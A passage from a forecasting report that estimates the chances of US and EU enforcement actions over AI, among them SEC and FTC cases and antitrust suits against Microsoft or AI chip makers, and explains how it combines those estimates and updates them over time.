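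| SEC charges a listed company worth over $10 billion over claims about AI | None in 48 months (11%) | Down: three-year investigations, focus on intentional fraud | 5% (2–12%) | Up: corrected accounts, a disclosed subpoena, an insider with documents |
| **Consumer protection** | | | | |
| FTC brings at least one new AI washing case | Five since January 2025 (91%) | Up slightly: uncounted cases | 93% (85–98%) | Down: an order from the White House to stop such cases |
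| FTC brings five or more | The same five (22%) | Up: uncounted cases, chance of another sweep | 30% (15–50%) | Up: a named sweep |
| FTC charges a frontier developer over safety practices | None in 48 months (11%) | Up: demands and testimony. Down: staff, lobbying | 18% (8–32%) | Up: a disclosed settlement offer, harm to many consumers. Down: a broad state settlement |
| **Competition** | | | | |
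| FTC brings a monopoly case against Microsoft | No case in 25 months of public investigation (19%) | Down: staff, changes in the OpenAI partnership | 15% (6–28%) | Up: testimony from Microsoft executives. Down: new license terms |
| Federal monopoly case mainly about AI chips, models or assistants | None in 48 months (11%) | Down: slow investigations, several close competitors | 5% (2–12%) | Up: a confirmed demand to Nvidia |
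| European Commission issues another interim order about AI | One in 48 months (30%) | Down: it has used this power only twice since 2019 | 20% (8–35%) | Up: a dominant platform suddenly shuts out rivals. Down: the EU court suspends the WhatsApp order |

The two monopoly estimates cover lawsuits rather than court rulings. Manifold's *Will there be a US federal antitrust ruling* puts a 37 percent chance on a final ruling against a frontier lab by the end of 2032, but it has only a handful of traders. Monopoly cases have taken about two to four years to reach a ruling on liability, so a yes would probably need a complaint by 2029 or 2030 and then a win for the government. If the government had a 60 percent chance of winning, 37 percent would imply at least a 62 percent chance of a suit in time, which seems too high given how little the agencies have done so far.

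We put the chance of at least one of the four rare American events (the second, fifth, sixth and seventh rows) at about 30 percent, though each is unlikely on its own. The chance would be 37 percent if the events were independent, and as low as 18 percent if they all depended on the same shift in White House policy. We chose a figure in between because the agencies share a president but investigate different conduct.

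The estimates should also change when nothing happens. Suppose the 18 percent chance of an FTC safety case consists of five percentage points for the months before July 2027 and 13 for the second half of the year. If June ends without a case, the chance for the rest of the year is 13 ÷ 95, or about 14 percent. It falls only slightly from 18 percent because an investigation of this kind is more likely to end in its second year than its first.

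For the same reason, a forecast that stops at the end of 2027 leaves out much of the chance that a case will be brought. If the investigation has a 40 percent chance of ever leading to charges, and any charges have a 75 percent chance of coming before the next president takes office in January 2029, the chance of charges by then is 30 percent.
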